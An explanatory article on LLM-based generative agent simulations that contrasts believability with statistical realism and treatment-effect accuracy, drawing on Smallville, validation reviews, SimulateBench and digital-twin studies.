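# Believability and accuracy in generative agent simulations: what plausible behaviour can and cannot support in quantitative prediction

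## What does a generative agent simulation produce, and what can be asked of it?

A generative agent is a large language model (LLM) prompted to behave as a person would. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt usually contains a persona, a description of the person, and many agents also have a memory that stores earlier events. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Generative Agents* for "computational software agents that simulate believable human behavior", and placed 25 of them in a small game town called Smallville. Researchers and companies have since used such agents for forecasting, giving them survey questions and experimental materials and treating the output as an estimate of how real people would answer or react.

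A game character only has to convince the player. When a simulation is used to forecast that a message will raise support for a carbon tax by four percentage points, the forecast must be judged by how close it is to the actual change, and it may be far off even if the agents convince every observer.

### From a prompt to a treatment effect

A simulated respondent typically starts as a paragraph of facts. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, re-ran a climate-psychology experiment this way, writing a profile for each of its 59,508 participants in 62 countries. One profile describes a 39-year-old man in the United States with a college education. He rated his social views at 87 on a scale from extremely liberal (0) to extremely conservative (100), owns a freezer and a washing machine, and thinks that 51 percent of climate scientists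 have concluded that humans are causing climate change. If the real participant had read a persuasive text, such as a message about the scientific consensus, the prompt includes it. The survey questions follow, and the model answers each with a number, such as a belief in climate change between 0 and 100. The researcher repeats this for every profile.

Personas vary in how much detail they contain. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe the most common kind, a line of explicit demographics such as age, sex and ethnicity. They warn that such a line can steer the model towards a stereotype or towards other kinds of text that mention those groups, such as a blog post about race. Some researchers imply the demographics with a name or a place instead, though a name also carries associations with income and class. The most detailed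 kind is the digital twin, an agent built from data about one real person. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), a news article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes how a team led by Joon Sung Park made 1,052 of these. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for two hours about their life and views. The team put the transcript in the agent's memory, together with notes about the interviewee that a language model had written from the standpoint of a psychologist, an economist or a sociologist.

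Single answers are rarely the point. Averaging them gives a mean, such as the expected level of support for a policy. Counting how many fall at each point of the scale gives a distribution. To get a treatment effect, the change in an outcome that an intervention causes, the researcher simulates a treated group and a control group and subtracts one mean from the other:

average treatment effect = mean answer of the treated group − mean answer of the control group

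In Li and Ji's simulation, the treated and control groups had profiles in the same format, but only the treated respondents' prompts contained the intervention text. If the treated group averages 64 on the belief scale and the control group averages 60, the simulated effect is 4 points.

A simulated sample can be as large as the researcher's budget allows, but its size can easily mislead. Adding respondents reduces sampling error, so a million simulated people would give the model's own mean almost exactly, without bringing that mean any closer to the human one. A narrow confidence interval around a simulated effect therefore shows how consistent the model's output is. Measuring how far that output is from human behaviour requires a comparison with people.

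### Three standards of success

Believability is the degree to which human observers judge an agent's behaviour to be what a person might do. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, survey how researchers have tested it. Raters rank transcripts from different agents against human ones, or try to tell which of two texts came from a person. These tests don't require knowing what any actual person did in the situation, so they are easy to run and can be used for open-ended behaviour with no right answer, such as planning a party. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a systematic review by Larooij and colleagues in which 22 of 35 papers on LLM social simulation relied mainly on believability for validation. The judges were humans or other language models, and sometimes the check was simple inspection.

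Statistical realism is the degree to which simulated answers match properties of real answers, such as means, distributions and group differences. Measuring it requires human data for comparison, though a survey is enough. Li and Ji's main measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between each participant's actual score and the simulated one, regardless of direction. Other properties need their own checks, because an agent population can match one and fail to match another. If half the public answers 20 and half answers 80, a simulation in which everybody answers 50 has the right mean but the wrong distribution. Anthis and colleagues give a real example from a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always picked 19 or 20, while people's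 choices were widely spread, with a median of 17.

The third standard, effect accuracy, is how close a simulated treatment effect comes to the one measured in people. Checking it requires an experiment with human treatment and control groups, which is often what the simulation was meant to replace.

A simulation can give realistic answers and still get the effect of a treatment wrong, because the effect is the difference between two averages and the errors in those averages may not cancel. Suppose real people average 61 on a 100-point scale in the control group and 62 in the treated group, and the simulation gives 60 and 64. Each simulated average is within two points of the real one, but the simulated effect is 4 points and the real effect is 1. A simulation that gives 40 and 41 is 21 points too low for both groups, yet it gets the effect exactly right because the two errors cancel. Most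 interventions in social science change answers only slightly, so a small error in an average can be several times the size of the effect.

### Direction, rank and magnitude

A simulated effect can be right in some respects and wrong in others, and what a user may conclude depends on which.

A simulation gets the direction right when it correctly predicts whether an intervention raises or lowers the outcome. That supports a judgement about whether to expect help or harm, and little else. Hullman and colleagues call comparing direction and statistical significance a coarse form of validation. Researchers mostly test interventions they expect to work, so a simulation that predicted a positive effect for everything would score well on a typical set of studies.

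When there are several interventions to choose from, rank accuracy matters more. It means placing the effects in the right order, whatever their sizes, so that the user can decide which candidates to try first. Li and Ji recommend using simulated directions and rankings to screen designs before a study with people. A correct ranking doesn't establish how large the effects are. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, wrote in a July 2026 commentary that a tool may show that one message will probably beat another and remain unreliable about "whether the difference will be tiny, modest or transformative". A correct ranking can also come with the wrong direction. If three campaigns really change vaccination rates by −3, −2 and −1 points, and the simulation predicts +1, +2 and +3, the ranking is perfect even though all three campaigns lower vaccination rates.

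Only the magnitude of an effect, measured in the units of the outcome, lets the user weigh an intervention against its cost or against an alternative outside the simulation. Researchers also need the magnitude to plan experiments. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who assumes an effect twice its real size will recruit about a quarter of the people required.

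### How to put a number on each

Four statistics recur in the research on simulated effects. The correlation, written r, measures how closely predicted and true effects rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. To compute it, take each intervention's distance from the average true effect and its distance from the average prediction, multiply the two, average the products over all interventions, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. That last division removes the units and the scale, which is why correlation cannot detect predictions that are uniformly too large. (Spearman's version does the same calculation on ranks, and so measures order alone.)

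Root mean square error measures the typical size of a prediction error in the units of the outcome. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true effects, so large errors count for more than small ones.

The calibration slope is the number by which predicted effects must be multiplied to match observed ones on average. Plot the true effects against the predicted ones, draw the best-fitting straight line, and its steepness is

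slope = r × (spread of true effects ÷ spread of predicted effects)

where "spread" is the standard deviation. A slope of 1 means that a prediction one point higher goes with a true effect one point higher on average. Below 1, the predictions are too large.

Finally, studies measure outcomes on different scales, such as points out of 100, trees planted or dollars given away. Cohen's d, a standardized effect size, makes them comparable by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation of the answers. A gain of 2 points among people whose answers have a standard deviation of 20 is a d of 0.1. If simulated people vary only half as much as real people, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 2-point gain is a d of 0.2. The standardized effect is then twice as large even though the raw effect is exactly right, so how accurate the simulation appears depends on which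 of the two a study reports.

Suppose five interventions, A to E, raise an outcome by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each prediction is exactly double the true effect, so the correlation is 1. The spread of the predictions is also double the true spread, so the slope is 1 × ½ = 0.5. The errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Their squares average 11, so the root mean square error is about 3.3 points, which is larger than the average true effect of 3. The table compares this simulation with two others that have different faults.

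| | A | B | C | D | E | Correlation | Slope | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Predictions doubled | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Neighbours swapped | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Predictions 3 points too high | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A user who looked only at correlation would rank the swapped predictions last, even though their typical error is less than a third of the others'. A ministry that funds any intervention worth at least 4 points would fund B, C, D and E if it relied on the doubled predictions, but only D and E are worth that much. If the ministry wanted only the best intervention, it would choose E with any of the three simulations.

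Doubling is also the easiest error to correct if the slope is known, because multiplying every prediction by 0.5 recovers the truth exactly. The slope alone is not enough to correct the last row, where it is a perfect 1 but 3 points must be subtracted from every prediction. In the swapped row, the predictions have the same spread as the truth, but the slope is 0.8 because some predictions are in the wrong order. Pulling them all towards their average would reduce the resulting error.

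In real studies, researchers can't observe true effects, so they compare predictions with estimates from human experiments, which contain sampling noise. This noise lowers the correlation and raises the root mean square error even for a flawless simulation, so some researchers adjust their correlations for it. On average, the noise doesn't change the slope.

### Where the distinction comes from

Park, first author of the Smallville work, contrasted believable agents with accurate ones in *Believability vs. Accuracy*, a lecture at Stanford in the autumn of 2024 (Park, 2024). He traced believability to the arts. Disney's animators wrote of drawings that seem to think and decide for themselves and so create an "illusion of life", and in 1994 the researcher J. Bates applied the idea to interactive software characters. Park placed his own earlier agents in this tradition and said their evaluation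 had essentially been a behavioural Turing test, a check on whether observers could take the machine's behaviour for a person's.

Accurate simulations, by contrast, are "predictions of the future", and researchers can test them by comparing their output with data on what people really did. Park described obstacles to doing this for individuals, groups and populations. Individuals are inconsistent, and their behaviour is too open-ended to score on any single axis. Groups have complex dynamics that some researchers think nobody can predict. Real data on whole populations may not exist, and when a simulation reproduces a published study, the model may have memorized the result. Park thought at the time that researchers could evaluate simulations of populations, but he considered the question still open for individuals and was unsure about groups.

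Park gave Stanford HAI a practical reason for wanting accuracy: "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate." He uses "accuracy" for any match with real data, whether survey answers or experimental effects. Li and Ji later separated the two because a simulation can match survey answers well but experimental effects poorly.

Park ended the lecture by observing that more accurate simulations are not necessarily more believable. Park gave the example of emotion. Agents may need to show it to give an illusion of life, but it may be unnecessary for forecasting how people will vote or what they will buy.

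## How is believability judged, and what does a high score show?

Joseph Bates brought the Disney animators' ideal to software characters. In *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994), he observed that many AI researchers had long wished for agents that seem to think, feel and live. Bates worked on the Oz project, which aimed to put emotional characters in interactive dramas. *Believable Agents*, an overview of this work on the University of Oxford's website, quotes him as saying that such characters make possible "the audience's suspension of disbelief".

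An audience that suspends disbelief wants the character to be convincing. The judge in Alan Turing's 1950 test is more sceptical and tries to tell from conversation which of two parties is the machine. The Smallville evaluation, which Park later called essentially a behavioural Turing test, borrowed from both traditions: its judges compared several answers, as Turing's judge does, and its characters were fictional, as Disney's were.

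### How the Smallville agents worked

Park and colleagues gave each of the 25 characters a one-paragraph biography. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. At each time step, GPT-3.5 Turbo, since surpassed by newer models, wrote a sentence about what the character was doing, and the game turned it into movement. Saying that an agent "remembers" or "decides" is shorthand, and Park and colleagues warn readers not to take it as a sign of human-like agency.

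Two days of a character's life would produce far more text than the model could process at once, so the team built three components to select what went into each prompt.

The memory stream is a time-stamped list, in plain English, of what the character has perceived and done. Whenever the model has to produce an action or an answer, the program scores every entry and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

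retrieval score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry is created. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush out got an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales each of the three scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

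Reflection adds general conclusions to the list. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model receives the latest 100 entries, proposes three questions about them, and writes down what the relevant entries imply. Without reflection, the agent for a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he ran into most often. With reflection, the prompt included the conclusion that Klaus is passionate about research, and the agent chose Maria, who shares that passion.

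Planning keeps behaviour coherent over time. The model drafts a day in five to eight blocks, then splits these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1 pm, though each lunch was believable by itself.

### The interviews and the ranking

After two game days the team interviewed the agents. There were five questions of each of five kinds:

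- self-knowledge, such as "Give an introduction of yourself"
- memory, such as who is running for mayor
- plans, such as what the character will be doing at 10 am tomorrow
- reactions, such as what the character would do if breakfast were burning
- reflections, such as which recent acquaintance the character would like to spend time with, and why

The agents answered the questions with the full architecture and with three cut-down versions that lacked some or all of its components. All four versions drew on the same two-day run, so they differed only in which memories the agents could use when answering. The team also hired a different crowdworker for each character to watch a replay of the character's life, read its memory stream and answer in its voice. Park checked one answer from each worker for coherence and had other workers redo four of the 25 sets.

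A separate group of 100 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, then judged the answers. Each person watched the replay of one character, with access to its memory stream, and saw one question of each kind with all five answers to it. They ranked the answers from most to least believable. The team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rate players from their game results.

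| Source of the answers | TrueSkill mean |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Under TrueSkill's default settings, the 6.9-point gap between the full architecture and the crowdworkers means that the full architecture would win about seven in eight comparisons. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent without any memories. Park and colleagues also report a standardized effect size of 8.16 between the highest- and lowest-rated conditions. This figure is based on TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, so it is not equivalent to the Cohen's d of an experiment on people, which is based on the variation in their answers.

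The experiment gives good evidence that memory, planning and reflection each make an agent more believable. The crowdworkers in the fourth row of the table were guessing what a fictional pharmacist, John Lin, would say, rather than answering as themselves. No real John Lin exists whose answers could show who guessed better, so the row doesn't show that the agents were more human than the workers. Park and colleagues describe the workers' answers as a check on basic competence and say that they don't represent the best that people could do.

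The score can't measure agreement with people, because no real person's behaviour served as a reference. The only answers that people wrote ranked fourth out of five, and their score was not significantly different from that of a program with no access to the character's past.

### The Valentine's party

The team also let the town run for two days. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez's agent had information about a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore's had information about his candidacy for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents had information about the party and 8 about the candidacy. The researchers checked each agent's claim to have the news by finding the conversation in which it had received it. The share of agent pairs with information about each other also rose, from 0.167 (50 of 300 possible pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs).

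Isabella's agent invited twelve others, and five came. Of the seven that stayed away, three mentioned other commitments, such as a painter's upcoming show. The other four said they were interested when the researchers asked, but had made no plan to go.

A party turnout of five out of twelve is believable, but the study had no human town for comparison. It therefore can't show whether that turnout is accurate, or whether news would reach half a real town and 172 new acquaintances would form in two days. The figures also come from a single run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars, so they don't show how much turnout would vary between runs.

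Researchers studying this kind of behaviour now look for statistical realism instead. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) states that language models still have significant difficulty accurately reproducing continuous sequences of human behaviour, such as the simulated days of Smallville's agents.

### From looking human to predicting humans

In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), a news article about Smallville, Park drew a hopeful conclusion: "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." He imagined researchers using such agents to study how an online forum would respond to a measure against disinformation, or how people would react to pandemic policies. The Smallville paper was more guarded. It advised that generative agents should never substitute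 for real human input in studies, and Park's lecture a year later described them as "only a plausible simulacra". Still, the route from "looks human" to "predicts humans" is an attractive one. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. People judge an agent's behaviour to be what a person might do.
2. If the behaviour differed from real people's in a way that mattered, the judges would notice.
3. So the agent behaves as people do in that situation.
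4. Agents that individually behave as people do will also behave as people do in a group.
5. So if an intervention changes what the agents do, it will change what people do in the same way and by the same amount.

Smallville supports the opening premise. The trouble starts with the assumption that judges would notice a difference that matters.

Believability scores may not show that an agent behaves as a person would, partly because they reward coherence and fluency, which language models have in abundance. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, report that models write longer, politer and more articulate replies than people do. Computational analyses find substantial differences in syntax between the two kinds of text, but untrained readers struggle to tell them apart. People forget things, contradict themselves and give very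 short answers, and a judge may well mark them down for it. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists hyper-accuracy, a tendency to be correct more often than people are, among the biases that simulated users are likely to introduce. This bias is hard to detect from a single answer, because a well-informed person could have given the same one.

Believability also concerns what a person *might* do, and a person might do many incompatible things. The painter's agent declined the party because of the upcoming show. If it had accepted because a hard-working painter would benefit from an evening off, no judge would have had reason to object. At most one of these answers can be a correct forecast for a given person on a given evening, but both are believable, so believability can't be used to choose between them.

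Changes of mind raise the same difficulty. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated updates deviated significantly, in the statistical sense, from human ones unless the agents began with realistic stances. The match got worse as the starting stances moved further from human ones. A conversation in which somebody starts out doubtful and ends up half-persuaded can read equally well whether or not the change matches a human one.

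Judges also can't see a base rate. Suppose 60 percent of real people would accept some offer and 90 percent of the agents accept it. Every transcript, whether of an acceptance or a refusal, may be flawless, because the error is in the proportions. A judge who read a hundred transcripts would find that about 90 agents accept, but would still need data from people to learn that the figure should be 60.

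*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated groups, scores this kind of error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares for each possible answer. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example, acceptances and refusals are each off by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. Earlier studies that *SimBench* cites found that members of simulated groups were too alike, that answers were too rational, and that models gave one answer where people would have given a range. These faults may not be visible in a single transcript.

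Park's step from individuals to groups has its own problem, because the agents all run on one model and share its tendencies. Smallville's agents were too agreeable, probably as a side effect of training the model to follow instructions. Other agents suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and her agent rarely said no, though neither idea suited the character. Over time, it even began to say it was interested in English literature. One accommodating host is unremarkable, but a bias shared by all the agents doesn't average out across the town. This is one reason why validating a whole simulated society requires data on real groups.

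Judges also cannot see the size of an intervention's effect, because they could find every answer in the treated and control groups believable whether the simulated difference was 1 point or 10.

*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) argues that a simulation can be faithful to observed patterns of behaviour even if people's actions vary greatly with circumstances that nobody can recreate. This seems right. For example, we can count how many guests usually come to a party, even if perhaps no one can foresee whether a particular painter will go. A defender of believability might object that human behaviour has no single right answer, so plausibility is the most anyone can ask for, but observed patterns still give a simulation something to match.

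### Does believability at least screen out bad simulations?

A low believability score could still expose gross failures, even though a high one may prove little. Larooij and Törnberg grant that subjective checks can be a useful initial test of plausibility. The Smallville simulation provides some evidence of how well such a test works.

The results are partly encouraging. Believability ratings fell with each component the team removed, and the faults that appeared were serious. Without her observations, the agent for Abigail, an animator, denied knowing an acquaintance. An agent that eats three lunches would spoil a forecast of how much people eat as well as a game, so it makes sense to discard it before paying for a comparison with human data.

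But the best-rated version also made many mistakes. Some agents failed to retrieve relevant memories. Tom's agent, for example, intended to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. Others made things up. When Isabella's agent discussed Sam's candidacy, it added that he would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told it so. Yuriko's agent described her neighbour, who shares the economist Adam Smith's name, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

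Other faults appeared while the simulation was running. As agents learned of more places, some began going to the bar for lunch. Some entered a one-person dormitory bathroom while it was occupied, apparently because such bathrooms usually hold several people, and a few walked into shops after closing time. Mei's agent greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it had been good talking to him, as always.

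An observer would notice the married couple's stilted conversation at once. The invented announcement sounds natural, so an observer could detect it only by checking it against the memory stream. But the announcement would do much more damage than the stilted conversation to a study of how rumours spread.

Screening for believability can also reject the wrong things. A cut-off just below the agent that lacked reflection and planning would have kept that agent and rejected the humans. A ranking also has no pass mark, since the best of five poor answers still comes first. Some of what judges dislike may not matter for forecasting. An agent that speaks stiffly to its husband could still give the right answer to a survey question. Judging believability is therefore a reasonable and easy way to test for incoherence, especially over long stretches of behaviour, but a pass or a fail is only weak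 evidence about whether the numbers are right.

### How much of the field has relied on it?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate simulations in which several LLM agents interact. They searched Scopus on 27 March 2025, which gave 209 papers, and followed up the reference lists of those that passed their filters. They kept 35 that explicitly aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. They excluded studies that generate synthetic survey data and studies of agents acting in isolation, such as agents built from interviews with real people, so their counts cover only simulated societies. One person did all the coding, which the authors acknowledge as a limitation.

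They distinguish subjective checks, which rely on someone's judgment, from objective ones, which compare the output statistically with data or with an established model. The table shows how many papers used each technique as a main or a supporting check. Some papers used more than one main technique.

| What the researchers relied on | Main check | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or language models | 12 | 2 |
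| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with earlier models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied on subjective checks alone, and 22 used them as their primary method. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* describes those 22 as relying mainly on believability, which is slightly imprecise because the subjective category also includes rough comparisons with known social patterns. In the preprint of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg count 14 papers that used human or LLM judges.

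Neither kind of subjective check is strong evidence. When a language model rates the output of a language model, the test is circular. Papers have also pointed to resemblance to known patterns, such as echo chambers or the "friendship paradox", by which most people have fewer friends than their friends do on average, but a model may have memorized these patterns, just as it may have memorized published experiments. The preprint adds that researchers can easily design a believability test that even poor output passes, for instance by asking whether a text came from an AI without showing a human text for comparison.

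Roughly half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence. Researchers compared simulated posts with real ones from Twitter and Reddit, and simulated players with people in published trust and bargaining games. One team set up shopping agents with part of the purchase histories in an Amazon dataset and tested them on the rest. Such comparisons can reveal errors that judges would miss. In a simulation of Reddit, agents tended to follow the early likes or dislikes on a comment, as people do. An observer would find this realistic, but the tendency was stronger among the agents than among people.

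Even so, Larooij and Törnberg conclude that objective checks rarely establish operational validity, meaning that the output is accurate enough for the model's purpose. For example, researchers studying how an algorithm changes behaviour on social media might check whether the agents' posts resemble real posts in style. That check doesn't show whether the agents share, reply and follow as users do, which is the behaviour the algorithm would act on. Most of the studies also reported only one run.

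### A stricter test of believability

In *How Far Are We from Believable AI Agents?*, Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried to make the standard more exact by replacing the judges with questions that have correct answers. Their benchmark, SimulateBench, gives a model a profile a few pages long and tells it to play that character. The model then answers about 150 multiple-choice questions on the character's fixed traits, social roles and relationships. The benchmark has 56 profiles and 8,400 questions in total. Most of the characters come from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*, and some are real people with the identifying details blurred.

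They measured consistency and robustness. Consistency is the model's accuracy on the questions. Robustness is how steady that accuracy remains when one detail of the profile changes, such as the character's age or surname, and the questions are adjusted to fit. They calculated robustness by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, so a lower number means steadier accuracy.

GPT-4 scored 0.93 for consistency in the role of Homer Simpson, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.74, and eight open models scored between 0.61 and 0.74. With three alternative surnames for Homer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about those in use now.

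The test's design is now more useful than its scores. Some questions had no answer in the profile, and the correct response was to say there wasn't enough information. GPT-4 got 97 percent of the relationship questions right when the profile contained the answer and 6 percent when it didn't. GPT-3.5, playing Homer, said it was Christian, although the profile doesn't mention a religion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model inferred this from Homer's ethnicity. It may equally have learned this from the series, in which the family goes to church.

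Xiao and colleagues count it as a hallucination when an agent invents details missing from its profile. That standard suits a game character, which should keep to its script, but not an agent used for forecasting. A real man with Homer's profile either has a religion or doesn't, even if the profile leaves it out, and a pollster wants to know which. An agent that always answered "not enough information" would score perfectly on these questions but predict nothing. A useful forecasting agent has to fill the gaps, and the way to check its answers is to ask the man himself.

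## How closely do agents match the particular people they are built from?

*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,052 digital twins, answer by answer, with the living Americans they represent, who answered the same questions. The team revised the paper in April and November 2026, and the revisions change some of its best-known results.

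### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

The two-hour interviews followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, in which researchers interview a cross-section of Americans about their lives. The script's 99 questions range from "tell me the story of your life" to questions about policing, health and last month's bills, and the AI interviewer added about 80 follow-up questions. Because other researchers had written the script, Park and colleagues could not tailor it to the later tests.

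Those tests were 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games for real money, and five experiments. Participants took them all twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always repeat their own answers. If somebody repeats only 80 percent of them, an agent that matches 80 percent is doing very well. The team therefore calculated

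normalized accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency

In the 2024 version, the interview-based agents, which ran on GPT-4o, matched 68.85 percent of participants' GSS answers. The participants themselves repeated 81.25 percent:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The study's well-known figure of 85 percent is this ratio. The agents actually got about 69 answers in 100 right.

Normalized accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose a man answers "agree" to a question 70 percent of the time and "disagree" otherwise, regardless of what he said before. He will give the same answer on two occasions 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but an agent that always says "agree" will match him 70 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of about 1.2 (0.70 / 0.58). The data include a similar case, in which GPT-4o agents scored 1.05 on whether participants had a supervisor at work.

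A method that uses no information about the individual can also score well above zero. In their November version, Park and colleagues tested a rule that gives everybody the sample's most common answer. On 132 of the GSS questions, it matched 57.2 percent of participants' answers, while participants repeated 78.8 percent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the rule a normalized accuracy of about 0.73. The newest interview-based agents matched 68.2 percent of the same answers, about halfway between the rule and the participants' own consistency. This comparison is calculated from the published figures, but it describes the agents' knowledge of individuals better than the 85 percent figure does.

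### What the revisions changed

In April 2026 the team removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, since an agent could look up the answers in the interview. They also built agents from survey data, giving each one the person's other GSS answers and personality questionnaire but not the answer it had to predict. Normalized accuracy was 83 percent for agents built from interviews, 82 percent for those built from surveys, 86 percent for those built from both, and 74 percent for those given only demographics.

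The near-tie between interviews and surveys was unexpected. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief on the 2024 results, had recommended in-depth interviews because they predict life outcomes better than traditional surveys and demographic questions. The comparison slightly favours the survey-based agents, because they could see answers to closely related questions. For example, an agent predicting a person's view of sex before marriage already had that person's view of sex between young teenagers.

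In November the team rebuilt every agent with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The table gives the share of GSS answers matched, with normalized accuracy in brackets. In the table, the GPT-4o agents given only demographics are at 71 percent, lower than the April figure.

| Information given to the agent | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
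| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 79.5% |

The newer model improved every kind of agent by about four points, including those given only demographics. Agents given interviews kept their advantage of about nine points, so a better model has not so far made up for a lack of information about the person.

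Most of that advantage remains when the agents are given much less of the interview. When the team deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript's questions and answers, the Opus agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This doesn't quite show that a 24-minute interview would be enough, because the remaining fifth came from every part of a two-hour conversation. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the agents depend much more on what people said than on how they said it.

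Interviews help partly because they contain the answers to some survey questions, as when a participant mentions being unable to work and the survey asks about employment. To measure this effect, the team dropped the 100 GSS questions that the GPT-4o agents could most easily answer this way. Normalized accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for agents built from interviews and rose from 0.71 to 0.73 for those built from demographics. The interview agents' lead shrank from 12 points to 7, so much of the original lead must have come from inference.

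For comparison, the team trained a conventional statistical model for each GSS question on other participants' answers to it, to predict a person's answer from their remaining survey answers and demographics. When trained on 200 people's answers, the models reached 69.8 percent, about the same as the interview-based agents. With about 840, they reached 72.6 percent, about the same as the agents that had both interviews and surveys. Unlike the statistical models, the agents had seen nobody's answers to the question, so they can be used on a question that no one has yet asked.

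### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues correlated each participant's five trait scores with their agent's. GPT-4o agents built from interviews reached a normalized correlation of 0.80, which is the agent's correlation with the person divided by the person's correlation with their own retest. With Opus 5.5, the raw correlation was 0.83 for agents built from interviews and 0.73 for those built from demographics, compared with 0.95 for the participants' own retest. The average error was 0.57 points with interviews and 0.65 with demographics, on a scale from 1 to 5.

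The results were different for the games, in which participants decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger, how much to entrust to another player, how much to return when trusted, how much to put into a common pool, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o agents built from interviews reached a normalized correlation of 0.66, but the team found no significant difference in average error between the types of agent. In a November reanalysis, the interview agents did slightly better than agents given demographics and as well as those given a short self-description.

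Opus 5.5 didn't improve on this. Giving agents the life-story interviews didn't measurably improve predictions of what people would do with a few dollars. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.285 for agents with interviews and 0.274 for agents with only demographics, compared with 0.386 for random guessing and 0.208 for the participants' own retest.

Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent in these games. In one group, 200 participants made the same choice in both rounds only 53 percent of the time. But inconsistency can't explain everything, because participants' first choices still predicted their second choices far better than the agents did. Within each game, the correlation across people averaged 0.44 for participants' first choices and 0.11 for the interview-based agents.

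### Matching answers without telling people apart

Agents can match most people's answers even when the correlation across people is low. Suppose 90 of 100 people agree with a statement and 10 disagree. Ten of their agents also disagree, but only 2 of those were built from people who disagree. The agents match those 2 people and 82 of the 90 who agree, so 84 percent of the answers match, but the correlation across people is only 0.11. If every agent agreed, 90 percent of the answers would match, but they would show no differences between people.

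One GSS question, for example, asks whether a police officer may ever hit a citizen who has used abusive language. GPT-4o agents matched 94 percent of participants' answers, a normalized accuracy of 1.0, but the correlation across people was −0.01. The agents reproduced the near-consensus but did not predict who dissented from it. That may be enough for a pollster who wants the overall percentage, but it is useless to a campaign that wants to know whom to call.

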